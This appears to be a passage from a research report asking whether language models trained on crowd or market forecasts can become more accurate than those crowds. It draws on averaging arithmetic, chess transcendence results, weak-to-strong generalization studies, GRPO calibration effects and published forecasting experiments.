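By a rough estimate from Goldberg's figures, removing the independent noise left in the group's average would have raised its accuracy only from 0.35 to about 0.353. All the psychologists had to spread their ratings over the scale in the same way, so the rise in accuracy from 0.28 to 0.35 with averaging means that the averaged ratings had about 64% of the variance of one person's ratings. The linear formula left 41% of one psychologist's variance unexplained. It left 20% of the group's smaller variance unexplained, which is 13% of one psychologist's variance. If the unexplained parts had been independent, averaging 29 of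 them would have reduced the 41% to 1.4%. Most of the 13% must therefore have been common to many of the psychologists, and only about 1 percentage point of it was independent.

Other studies of groups had mixed results. Armstrong describes one in which 16 sales managers predicted the success of life insurance agents. Formulas fitted to individual managers improved accuracy slightly, but a consensus formula did not improve on the managers' combined forecast. In the study of faculty ratings in Dawes's table, a formula fitted to an admissions committee's average rating did better than the rating itself (0.25 against 0.19). But the committee's figure comes from only 23 students, too few to establish such a small difference.

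The most favourable case is Wiggins and Kohen's 1971 study, which supplies the second row of Dawes's table. Psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. (Armstrong reports 98 judges and 110 students, while Dawes reports 80 and 90.) The formula modelling each judge was more accurate than that judge. According to Armstrong, most of these formulas were also more accurate than the combined forecast of all the judges.

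That last result probably reflects errors the judges shared, because averaging the judgments of 80 or 98 people removes nearly all independent errors. For instance, many judges may have overrated the same student because of an unusual combination of measures that a linear formula ignores. Averaging more judges wouldn't remove such an error, but fitting a formula across many students can.

### What averaging people leaves behind

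The arithmetic for a crowd forecast is similar. Suppose that each person's forecast contains noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is a variance of 0.04. If n people's errors have a correlation of r with one another, the variance of the error in their average is

0.04 × [r + (1 − r)/n].

| People averaged | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
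| 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0112 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0083 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.0080 |

If all of this error is noise and the crowd has no private information, each number is also the most a perfectly trained imitator could gain in Brier score. The possible gain is large for one person but only 0.0004 for a hundred independent people. A model with a typical fitting error of 2 percentage points would lose that entire 0.0004.

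When people's errors are correlated, adding more people soon makes little difference. Going from ten people to a hundred reduces the variance only from 0.0112 to 0.0083, and adding more can't bring it below 0.0080. This leaves more variance for a model to remove, but only if the shared errors are of a kind it can remove.

Suppose most forecasters misread the fine print of one question and forecast 9 points too high. On the next question of the same type, they misread something else and forecast 9 points too low. If nothing in the model's input predicts these mistakes, they count as noise, even though most of the crowd makes them. The model learns from both questions, so the errors cancel. But if the crowd is 9 points too high on every question of that type, the model learns this shared error.

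| Error | Does adding people remove it? | Does fitting across questions remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| One person's error on one question | Yes | Yes |
| The whole crowd's error on one question | No | Yes, if the input doesn't predict it |
| The whole crowd's error on all similar questions | No | No |

A model can therefore average over questions as well as people, whereas a larger crowd averages only over people. How much this helps depends on the error that the forecasters share. For the hundred people whose errors correlate at 0.2, the model can remove the full 0.0083 if the shared error changes unpredictably from question to question. If the shared error recurs on all similar questions, the model can remove only the individual errors, which contribute 0.0003. A developer can't tell which case applies from how much the forecasters disagree, because the forecasts on any one question would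 look equally scattered in both.

The BIN (bias, information and noise) model, which Satopää and other colleagues published in 2021, estimates such components from forecasts and outcomes. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, information is the variation in forecasts that tracks outcomes, and noise is the variation that doesn't.

Averaging forecasts reduces noise but not bias, so noise makes up a smaller share of a crowd's error than of an individual's. Suppose each forecaster has a noise variance of 0.04 and a bias of 10 percentage points, which adds 0.01 to the squared error. Noise then makes up 80% of one forecaster's error from these two sources, but only 29% for the average of ten independent forecasters and 4% for the average of a hundred. Evidence that individual forecasters are very noisy is therefore weak evidence that a model trained to match the crowd can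 beat it.

### Majority votes in chess

Zhang and colleagues trained their chess models on games from Lichess, a free chess site whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. The training data consisted of the written moves and result of each game, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model was a transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) with 50 million parameters, trained to continue the text of a game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

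Such a model gives a probability to each possible move, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1 it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, so it blunders about as often as the players in its data did. Near temperature 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Suppose that in some position half the players find the right move, a quarter make one mistake and a quarter make another. At temperature 1 the model is right half the time. Near 0 it is almost always right, because the right move is more common than either mistake. Lowering the temperature works like having the players vote and choosing the most popular move.

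At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage takes roughly 95% of the points. Yet lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's average estimated chance of winning per position only from 37.8% to 40.0%. The improvement was concentrated in a few positions where avoiding a blunder mattered a lot.

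Zhang and colleagues also prove that low temperature is necessary for a model to beat the best player in their setting. If every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a model that samples from their combined moves gets the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's result. The model can exceed that limit only by choosing the most popular move instead of copying how often people play each one.

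The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make less varied mistakes, which leaves less for a vote to correct. To check this, they measured how varied the moves were in common positions, and found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. But their measure covers mainly openings and endgames, since most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. The two successful models also stopped at around 1500, so a limit on how well a model of this size can play without seeing the board could also explain the third model's result.

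*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* shows why varied mistakes matter, using a model trained on sentences that simulated experts wrote about invented facts. When a hundred experts each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers varied so much that the correct answer was still the most common. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

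This mechanism is *skill denoising*, one of three in the taxonomy. In *skill selection*, most people share a misconception about a topic, but those who understand it write about it more often, so the correct answer is still the most common one in the data. In *skill generalization*, the model combines facts that no single expert knew together. A model in the experiments did this for 34% of test questions, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which facts occur together.

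### When the labels are already votes

The chess result is an encouraging precedent for forecasting, but Zhang and colleagues compared their models with the best individual player, while a forecasting model has to beat the crowd's combined forecast. The chess counterpart of that forecast is the majority vote. In their theory, a model at the lowest temperature plays exactly the move that the vote would choose, so it can beat every individual voter but only tie with the vote.

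A platform that publishes a median or a weighted average has already removed most of the noise. It may also have partly selected for skill by giving more weight to forecasters with good records, as the organisers of the intelligence tournament did. A model trained on the published number isn't given the individual forecasts or told who made them, so it can't combine them again with better weights.

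Averaging across similar cases does carry over from chess to forecasting. After about move 15, nearly every chess position is new, so the model can't just tally the moves players made in that position and has to generalise from similar ones. A forecasting model does the same with questions, so it can remove errors that a whole crowd made on one question. How often real crowds make such errors has to be measured and can't be inferred from chess or invented facts.

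Sampling can be a problem here too, because an LLM trained to write out crowd forecasts as text can learn how often each number occurs instead of their average. In the earlier example with crowd forecasts of 50% and 70%, the model that always answers 60% has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that answers 50% or 70% at random scores 0.25, because it reproduces the crowd's variation without any of the private information that might have justified it. This model only ties with the crowd if the crowd's variation was pure noise, and does worse if the variation reflected private information.

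Lowering the temperature removes noise less reliably here than in chess, because it favours the most common label over the average. If six in ten labels were 50% and the rest were 70%, the most common label would be 50%, but the average would be 58%. Averaging many sampled answers gets close to 58%. A reward based on squared error, like the one Levy used, also pushes each answer towards the average during training. Without either step, a model's answers can be as noisy as the crowd's, even if it has learned enough to beat a noisy crowd.

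## Can a model beat the crowd with evidence the crowd missed?

A crowd's forecasts vary between similar questions partly because of random error, but also because forecasters may read a relevant report before answering one question and miss an equally relevant report on the next. A model can use both reports if its input includes them. How much this helps depends on how often the crowd reacted to such reports in the training data.

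### When the crowd notices only some of the time

Suppose a certain kind of report, such as a regulator's warning letter to a drug company, raises the chance of a delayed product launch from 50% to 70%. This example covers only questions where such a report exists and the model sees it.

If the crowd never reacts to these reports, it always forecasts 50%. A perfectly trained imitator then learns to forecast 50% too, so the report in its input doesn't affect its forecast. If the crowd always reacts, both forecast 70% and are equally accurate. The imitator can beat the crowd only if the crowd reacts on some questions but not all.

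Suppose the true chance is 70% and the crowd notices the report on 60% of the questions. The crowd forecasts 70% on those, which is correct, and 50% on the rest, which is 20 points too low. Its mean squared error from the true chance is 0.4 × 0.20² = 0.016. The model's inputs don't show which reports the crowd noticed, so it learns to forecast the crowd's average, 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. That is always 8 points too low, for an error of 0.08² = 0.0064. The model's Brier score is better by 0.0096, even though the crowd is more accurate on most of the questions, because squared error penalises a few large misses more than many small ones.

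In general, if the crowd notices a share a of the reports and each report shifts the true chance by d, the crowd's error is (1 − a)d² and the imitator's is (1 − a)²d². The difference is a(1 − a)d², which is largest when a is one half.

| Share of reports the crowd notices | Crowd's error | Imitator's forecast | Imitator's error | Imitator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0400 | 50% | 0.0400 | 0 |
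| 20% | 0.0320 | 54% | 0.0256 | 0.0064 |
| 50% | 0.0200 | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 60% | 0.0160 | 62% | 0.0064 | 0.0096 |
| 80% | 0.0080 | 66% | 0.0016 | 0.0064 |
| 100% | 0 | 70% | 0 | 0 |

The imitator still gives the report too little weight in every row except the last. In the row where its gain is largest, its forecast moves only 10 points when it should move 20. Training it on more crowd labels would not change that.

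The gain shrinks if the model can predict when the crowd will notice a report. Suppose half the reports make the national news and the crowd notices all of them, while the other half appear only in trade journals and the crowd notices 20%. The crowd still notices 60% overall. But if the model's inputs include where each report appeared, it learns to forecast 70% for the first half and 54% for the second, because it also learns how often the crowd misses reports in trade journals. Its gain falls from 0.0096 to 0.0032.

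The way a platform combines forecasts also matters. If each of 101 forecasters has an independent 60% chance of noticing a report, their mean forecast is close to 62% on every question, which is already the imitator's forecast. Their median is 70% on about 98% of the questions, because a majority almost always notices the report. In both cases, the model has almost nothing to gain. The example only works if the crowd's members tend to notice or miss a report together, perhaps because someone did or didn't post it in the question's comment thread, or if the forecast comes from a market where one well-funded trader can move the price.

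It also matters why the crowd didn't react to some of the warning letters. Suppose that 40% of the letters concern trivial paperwork and leave the chance at 50%, and that forecasters can recognize these letters but the model can't. The crowd's labels are the same as before, 70% on 60% of the questions and 50% on the rest, but now all of them are correct. The imitator still forecasts 62% and is now worse than the crowd by 0.0096. The crowd again has private information, and the labels alone don't show whether it had such information or was careless.

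### What the model knew before training

A model that matched the crowd perfectly would give no weight to evidence the crowd always ignores. But training is never perfect, and it starts from an LLM already trained on text about many warning letters and product delays. The model may still give weight to a report even if none of the crowd forecasts it was trained on reflect it.

Suppose the crowd in the example always forecasts 50%, and the LLM forecasts 80% before any training on crowd forecasts. The report has shifted the LLM's forecast in the right direction, but too far. Training then moves the forecast towards 50%.

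| Distance moved towards the crowd | Forecast | Squared error from the true 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.01 |
| One third | 70% | 0 |
| Two thirds | 60% | 0.01 |
| All the way | 50% | 0.04 |

The model is more accurate than the crowd at every stage except the last, when they are equally accurate. A developer might still want to train it, because crowd labels could improve its forecasts on questions where it starts out worse than the crowd.

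If the LLM had misread the report as good news and started at 30%, training would have improved its forecast up to 50% without beating the crowd. Imperfect imitation helps only if the model's remaining differences from the crowd move its forecast closer to the truth. Whether they do depends on what the model learned before it saw any crowd forecasts.

### The weak-to-strong experiments

The best-known experiments on this question used AI models as the flawed teachers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had small language models supervise large ones. They call it *weak-to-strong generalization* when the large model becomes more accurate than the small model that labelled its training data.

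Researchers first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with good labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

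Their main measure, *performance gap recovered*, is

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor).

The share of the gap recovered is 0 if the student only equals its supervisor and 1 if the flawed labels work as well as correct ones. In a side experiment on recognising images, the supervisor was AlexNet, a network from 2012 that got 56.6% right. A student built on a much stronger vision model got 64.2% right after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 42% of the gap.

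On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but over 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker than the student. Larger students recovered more on the language tasks but less on chess. When predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

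Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, so a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. But the results were worst on the preference task, which is arguably the closest to forecasting because the input doesn't fully determine the correct label.

### How the students came to copy mistakes

Burns and colleagues expected that a student with unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly and so be no more accurate. They saw signs of this even with limited data. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. The student was learning the kinds of errors its supervisor tended to make, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorises particular examples.

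On the language tasks, stopping training when the student's accuracy against the correct answers peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. It recovered 10 points more than stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels. On the preference task, it recovered about 5 points more than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because finding the peak requires the correct answers.

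Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. One explanation is that a small model's mistakes follow odd patterns that a large model never needed to learn.

Further tests show how much the type of mistake matters. On a set of science questions, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could easily reproduce their answers. The student was barely more accurate than these supervisors. They then created equally accurate labels by flipping correct answers at random, and the student became far more accurate than those labels. When they added random flips to the answers of an easily copied supervisor, the student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. In this report's terms, training removed the noise and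 kept the shared error.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included the supervisor's answer. The share of the gap that students recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A forecasting model is in a similar position to these students when the news articles it is given quote the market price.

Burns and colleagues also made students copy their supervisors less by replacing part of each label with the student's own answer, rounded to a definite yes or no. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap typically recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

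The technique would be risky for probability forecasts. With the setting used for the largest students, the student's own answer makes up 75% of the label. If the crowd says 60% and the student's answer rounds to yes, the new label is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 100% = 90%. Pushing labels towards certainty makes sense when a question has an answer that the model could work out, but an event with a true chance of 60% should get a forecast of 60%.

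### What disagreement with the labels can show

Charikar and colleagues tested their theorem on synthetic and real data. They found that a student's gain over its supervisor roughly equalled the misfit, the mean squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. Students that disagreed more with their supervisors therefore improved on them more.

A short calculation shows what the theorem needs. For a model forecast f, a crowd forecast q and an outcome y,

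(q − y)² − (f − y)² = 2(f − q)(y − q) − (f − q)².

The left side is the model's gain on one question. On the right, the last term is the misfit, which reduces the gain. The first term is positive when the model's forecast differs from the crowd's in the direction of the outcome. The average gain equals the misfit only if the first term averages twice the misfit. A perfectly trained imitator meets this condition when the crowd has no private information, but other models may not.

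Here are three possible forecasts for the original example, where the crowd notices 60% of the reports and the true chance is always 70%:

| Model's forecast | Misfit with the crowd | Error from the true chance | Gain over the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.0160 | 0.0256 | −0.0096 |
| 62% | 0.0096 | 0.0064 | +0.0096 |
| 70% | 0.0160 | 0 | +0.0160 |

The theorem describes the middle row. The models that forecast 54% and 70% differ from the crowd by the same amount, but one is much worse than the crowd and the other is perfect. Xu and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that drops several assumptions, including that the student could represent the truth. Their version adds a leftover term and guarantees a gain only when that term is small enough.

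A developer can measure the misfit without waiting for any outcomes, but the misfit can't, in general, establish that the student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* by constructing two worlds with identical inputs and labels, and therefore identical students. In both worlds, the student drops a component of the labels that it can't reproduce. In the first world that component was a mistake, so the student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's. In the second it was true, so the student's error is 1 higher. Without some correct answers, no method can tell the two worlds apart, even with unlimited labelled examples. Any method will therefore be wrong at least half the time, in at least one of the worlds, about whether the student improved.

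The two kinds of warning letter have the same structure. A model trained to match the crowd forecasts 62% whether the crowd overlooked the report or had good reason to dismiss it. Only outcomes can show which of these happened.

### Why stopping early can help

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 describes the effect of stopping training early more precisely. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a simple neural network teacher whose only weakness is its small size. An infinitely large student starts from zero and trains on the teacher's answers. After unlimited training, the student's error equals the teacher's, but it can be much lower if training stops at an intermediate point.

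This works because the student learns some patterns faster than others. In the favourable case, it learns the pattern the teacher was trained to learn before it learns most of the teacher's mistakes. Its error can then fall to about the square of the teacher's, on a scale where a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01. No choice of when to stop training can do better than the square. If the truth combines simple and complex patterns, the best time to stop can differ between them, and the improvement may be smaller. These results rest on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette assume holds for the actual networks, though their simulations match it closely.

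The gain does not always come from early stopping. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a different pair of networks and find that the role of early stopping depends on the amount of data. With plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, and overtraining can later undo some of the improvement. If data are scarce, the student can sometimes fit the flawed labels completely and still beat its teacher, but it fails with too few examples.

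None of this helps with evidence that the crowd always ignores. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, the student can't recover patterns that the teacher was too small to represent, no matter when the developer stops training. Their student starts from zero, so the labels are its only source of knowledge. Moniri and Hassani (2025) show in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student with broad pretraining can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and use its pretraining to learn hard ones that the teacher can't capture.

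A forecasting LLM more closely resembles Moniri and Hassani's student. It could learn the task and roughly how confident to be from crowd labels, and learn what a warning letter implies from other text. This is the most plausible way for a model trained to imitate a crowd to use evidence the crowd never used, but the gain is much less certain than the gain from averaging uneven reactions.

### What would have to hold for crowd probabilities

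The model would need relevant knowledge that the crowd doesn't use. Burns and colleagues could be confident that their student models had such knowledge because the students were far stronger than their supervisors at the same tasks. A forecasting crowd may well be more accurate than the LLM before training, which would make "weak-to-strong" a poor description, although the LLM could still be better at using particular kinds of evidence.

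The crowd's habit of overlooking the evidence would also have to be harder to learn than its good judgement. The experiments are probably too optimistic about this. Burns and colleagues warn that their student models had never learned to predict small models' answers, whereas LLMs learn from enormous amounts of human writing. If people usually overlook a certain kind of report, an LLM may easily predict that they will. Consistent mistakes are also much easier to copy than scattered ones. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest prompts, the students learned those mistakes much faster than a small model's ordinary ones.

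*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that earlier theoretical work generally assumes clean data, though in practice both the teacher and the examples it labels often have systematic biases.

The developer would then have to decide when to stop training. Outcomes are a better guide than agreement with the crowd, which can keep improving while the model learns to ignore useful evidence. The developer could save several versions of the model during training and keep the one with the best Brier score on resolved questions. The training labels would still all be crowd forecasts, but some of the model's accuracy would come from using outcomes to choose the version.

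A model may also retain information that its answers no longer reflect. Burns and colleagues trained student models on weak labels, then used correct answers to fit a simple classifier to the students' internal activity. The classifier was 78% accurate, compared with 72% when the students had not been trained on weak labels and 82% when the whole model was trained on correct answers. Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to extract, although fitting the classifier still required some correct answers.

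Another approach is to ignore labels that are likely to be wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this by using a weak teacher's internal activity to learn when its labels are reliable. A crowd has no comparable internal activity, but a developer might use the number of forecasters or trading volume instead. *Trust Functions* also warns that confidently wrong labels can do great damage when new cases differ from the training data.

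Finally, gains in these experiments may look larger than they would on a Brier score. Burns and colleagues mostly measured accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. If we counted any forecast above 50% as a "yes" in the warning-letter example, the imitator's 62% would score the same as the ideal 70%, but its Brier score would be worse by 0.0064 on average. The language tasks may also have been unusually easy to improve on, since the students had probably met similar questions in pretraining. A similar problem arises in forecasting when the event happened before the model's training text ended.

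### Evidence that arrives only when the model is used

A developer can also give a trained model better information than it had during training, such as newer articles or results from a wider search, without needing new labels. The new information helps if the model has learned a rule for turning evidence into probabilities and that rule still holds for the new material.

Suppose the imitator has learned to forecast 62% when it is given a warning letter and 50% otherwise. A letter arrives on Tuesday, when the latest crowd forecast is Monday's 50%. If the true chance is 70%, the model's squared error is 0.0064 and the crowd's is 0.04. Most of the model's advantage comes from the extra day. If the crowd also updates on Tuesday and notices the letter 60% of the time, the model's expected advantage falls from 0.0336 to 0.0096. The model also gives new letters too little weight, as it learned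 to do in training.

Giving a trained model a better search can make it more accurate but still leave errors when the search finds nothing. Suppose that letters exist on half of all questions and that the crowd always reacts correctly, but the search used in training finds only half of the letters. When that search finds no letter, there is still a one-in-three chance that one exists. The model therefore learns to forecast 56.7% on those questions, because that is the crowd's average forecast. If the developer then switches to a search that finds every letter, the model correctly forecasts 70% whenever there is one. When there is none, it still forecasts 56.7%, although the true chance is now 50%. Its average squared error falls by two thirds, from 0.0067 to 0.0022. The remaining error occurs because the model still forecasts as if there were a one-in-three chance that the search had missed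 a letter.

A wider search can also return false or misleading material, and Levy's models followed incorrect summaries even after training.

The training theory gives only limited reassurance about new evidence. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes "coverage expansion", in which a student does well on cases where its teacher lacked confidence. The theorem behind this requires the student's answers to be stable across similar inputs, which is plausible for another warning letter in slightly different words but less plausible for a type of document that never appeared in training.

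Some new evidence is useful only when combined with other evidence. One article might report that a factory has closed, and another that a product depends on a part made there. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tested a model on combining invented facts, and letting it write out the connecting fact first raised its accuracy from 34% to over 60%. A forecasting model that reasons in writing may therefore gain more from a wider search than one that only outputs a number, unless training on crowd forecasts has taught it to disregard its own reasoning.

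Better evidence won't improve the forecasts of a model that has only learned what crowds usually predict. If crowds give most questions about launch deadlines around 20%, a model can match many of their forecasts by recognising the type of question and answering 20%. It could look well trained and still answer 20% after reading that the launch had taken place that morning. A developer can check for this by changing one article and leaving everything else the same. If the forecast barely moves when the developer replaces a warning letter with a letter of approval, the model isn't using the letter.

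A model can also use the crowd's current forecast as evidence when making its own. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for news and also receives the market price. It scored 0.075 on a set of questions where the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). Improving on the price is hard. An earlier LLM forecaster that also received it scored 0.109 and would have done better by repeating it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the new system's gain came from new evidence and how much from better use of the price. The price was also an input rather than a training label, so the result doesn't show that training a model to match the crowd can produce such a gain.

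## What happened when forecasting models were trained on crowd forecasts?

An experiment can show that a model has become more accurate than the crowd it copied only if all the model's training labels are crowd forecasts and the test scores both the model and the crowd on outcomes. Researchers have published experiments that meet one condition or the other, but apparently none that meet both.

### Autocast

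*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment with crowd labels. The experiment used Autocast, a dataset of 6,707 questions from three forecasting platforms, including Metaculus, with the history of the crowd's forecasts on each question. The dataset pairs the questions with more than 200 gigabytes of dated news, so that a model can forecast past events using only articles published before each question closed.

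Zou and colleagues gave one model the ten most relevant articles on each question and trained it on outcomes alone. Another model read one article per day and updated its forecast after each. Its training label for each day was the average of that day's crowd forecast and the outcome, so if the crowd said 30% and the event later happened, the label was 65%. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a crowd changes its forecast when relevant news arrives, and that a model can't learn about these changes from the final outcome.

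On true/false questions that resolved after mid-2021, the crowd's last forecast before closing was right 92.4% of the time. The best model trained on outcomes alone was right 65.4% of the time and the best one trained on the averaged labels 63.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The crowd forecasts may have improved calibration rather than accuracy. The largest outcome-trained model had a calibration error of 40%, compared with 17% for the models trained on averaged labels and 8% for the crowd. But the two kinds of model also differed in design, so the labels may not explain all of the difference in calibration.

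The test scored models against actual outcomes, so it could have shown a model beating the crowd. But even that result would have been little evidence that a model trained only to match the crowd can beat it, because half of every averaged label was the outcome itself. The models were also tiny by current standards (4.3 billion parameters at most), so the gap of nearly 30 points is mainly of historical interest.

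Nearly half of the questions in Zou and colleagues' dataset were still open, and they also suggested training on these with the crowd forecast as the only label. Three years later, Levy trained models on open questions this way.

### Polymarket prices as labels

Levy's main experiment used the prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions both as labels and as the yardstick. These are the average scores (negative cross-entropy with the price, so higher is better) for three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available LLMs:

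| Forecaster | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |
| Always 50% | −0.69 | not trained |

The last row comes from the formula, not the thesis, because a forecast of 50% scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, whatever the price is. All three Qwen models started well below that, and Claude was only slightly above it. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident forecasts that are far from the price (Levy capped the penalty at 5 per question), so a model can raise its score a lot just by learning to avoid them.

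A model could also score well by learning only the average price. If that average were 15%, a model that answered 15% to every question without reading any news would score −0.42, the same as the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. If it were 10%, always answering 10% would score −0.33. Averages that low are plausible, since Polymarket splits many events into one yes/no question per candidate and most candidates lose. The thesis doesn't report the average price, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better use of the news.

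The trained models responded somewhat to the news, and sometimes too much. In one of Levy's examples, a summary incorrectly described events after a ceasefire between Israel and Iran and included the conclusion that the ceasefire had already broken down. The model gave a 100% probability that the ceasefire would break, while the market was trading at 0.6%.

Larger models did no better after training than smaller ones, but Levy made only two runs per size, and the best and worst runs both used the largest model. With so few runs, the experiment could have detected only a large effect of model size. The trained models' win over Claude depended on how much news the models got. When Levy supplied longer summaries, the trained models improved somewhat, but Claude improved considerably more.

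The scores come from the last 128 questions, which the models hadn't seen. Levy regrets not choosing test questions from a later period than the training questions, though he says that in his more recent experience this makes little difference. He also checked whether the news summaries had revealed the market price. Four of the 512 short summaries quoted it exactly or almost exactly. He calculates that this could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, compared with a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between the trained models and Claude.

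These are reasonable checks on how well the models learned to match the market. But the experiment could not have shown that a model was more accurate than the market, because it scored the models against market prices. Levy used prices because he considered markets the most accurate source of probabilities available, but that is a stronger reason for training models on prices than for scoring them against prices.

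### Why outcome labels did so badly in Levy's tests

Levy preferred prices partly because outcome labels had failed in his own experiments. They failed in the arithmetic test with simulated coin flips, and again when he trained models on real outcomes, using resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus and a tool that let the models read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question, for a Brier score of 0.25. Levy blamed the randomness of single outcomes.

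The training method may be partly to blame. In a note dated October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the step in GRPO that divides by the spread of the rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) changed his mind.

Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own true chance of a Yes. They trained a very simple model to learn these chances from the outcomes. With standard GRPO, the model gave the lowest possible forecast (1%) for every category with a true chance below 50%, and the highest (99%) for every category above 50%. Its calibration error was 0.239, which fell to 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They found the same pattern when they trained an LLM to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, where removing the division cut the calibration error from 0.292 to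 0.036.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the true chance is 70%, the model gives two answers of 80% and two of 90%, and the reward is the negative squared error. (Bereket and Leskovec's main experiments used a logarithmic reward, but the mechanism is the same.)

| Outcome | Reward for 80% | Reward for 90% | 80% after GRPO's adjustment | 90% after GRPO's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
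| Yes (7 times in 10) | −0.04 | −0.01 | −1 | +1 |
| No (3 times in 10) | −0.64 | −0.81 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The average raw reward is higher for 80%, which is closer to the truth than 90%. An answer of 90% scores slightly better than 80% when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. But after GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the spread, the large loss has no more weight than the small gain. The event happens more often than not, so training makes the model more likely to answer 90%. Training then favours 95% over 90% in the same way, and so on up to the limit.

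In effect, each question pushes the forecast up or down with equal weight. When a model's answers to a question are close together, this equal weighting moves its forecast towards the median label instead of the average. The median of a set of 0s and 1s is nearly always 0 or 1, which is why outcome labels lead to overconfidence. The median of a set of crowd forecasts is usually close to their average, so the same flaw does much less harm with crowd labels.

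Levy's comparison therefore favoured prices. The division may well explain why training on coin flips was worse than not training on the answers. It probably doesn't explain why his models answered 50% to every real question, since that is the opposite of overconfidence. His original explanation for those answers, too much noise and too few questions, seems more likely.

### How well do outcome-trained models do against the market?

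Training on outcome labels had already produced better results. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and about 100,000 more generated by a program. They gave the model news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and used the negative Brier score as its reward. They trained it on each question once, in chronological order.

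Standard GRPO again made the model overconfident, with 39.3% of its forecasts within 10 points of 0% or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, only 7.9% were, but some answers turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The best system used a related method that doesn't divide by the spread, penalized gibberish, and combined the forecasts of seven runs.

They tested it on 1,265 Polymarket questions with forecast dates after every training question had resolved, and compared each forecast with the market price at the same moment:

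| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Best trained system | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

This test could have shown the model becoming more accurate than the market, but the market was still ahead by 0.039 after training, far more than chance could explain. Training closed about 40% of the original gap. Levy's thesis describes these results as weaker than his own and attributes the difference to the use of outcomes as labels. But the scores can't be compared, because Levy measured closeness to the market price and Turtel and colleagues measured accuracy.

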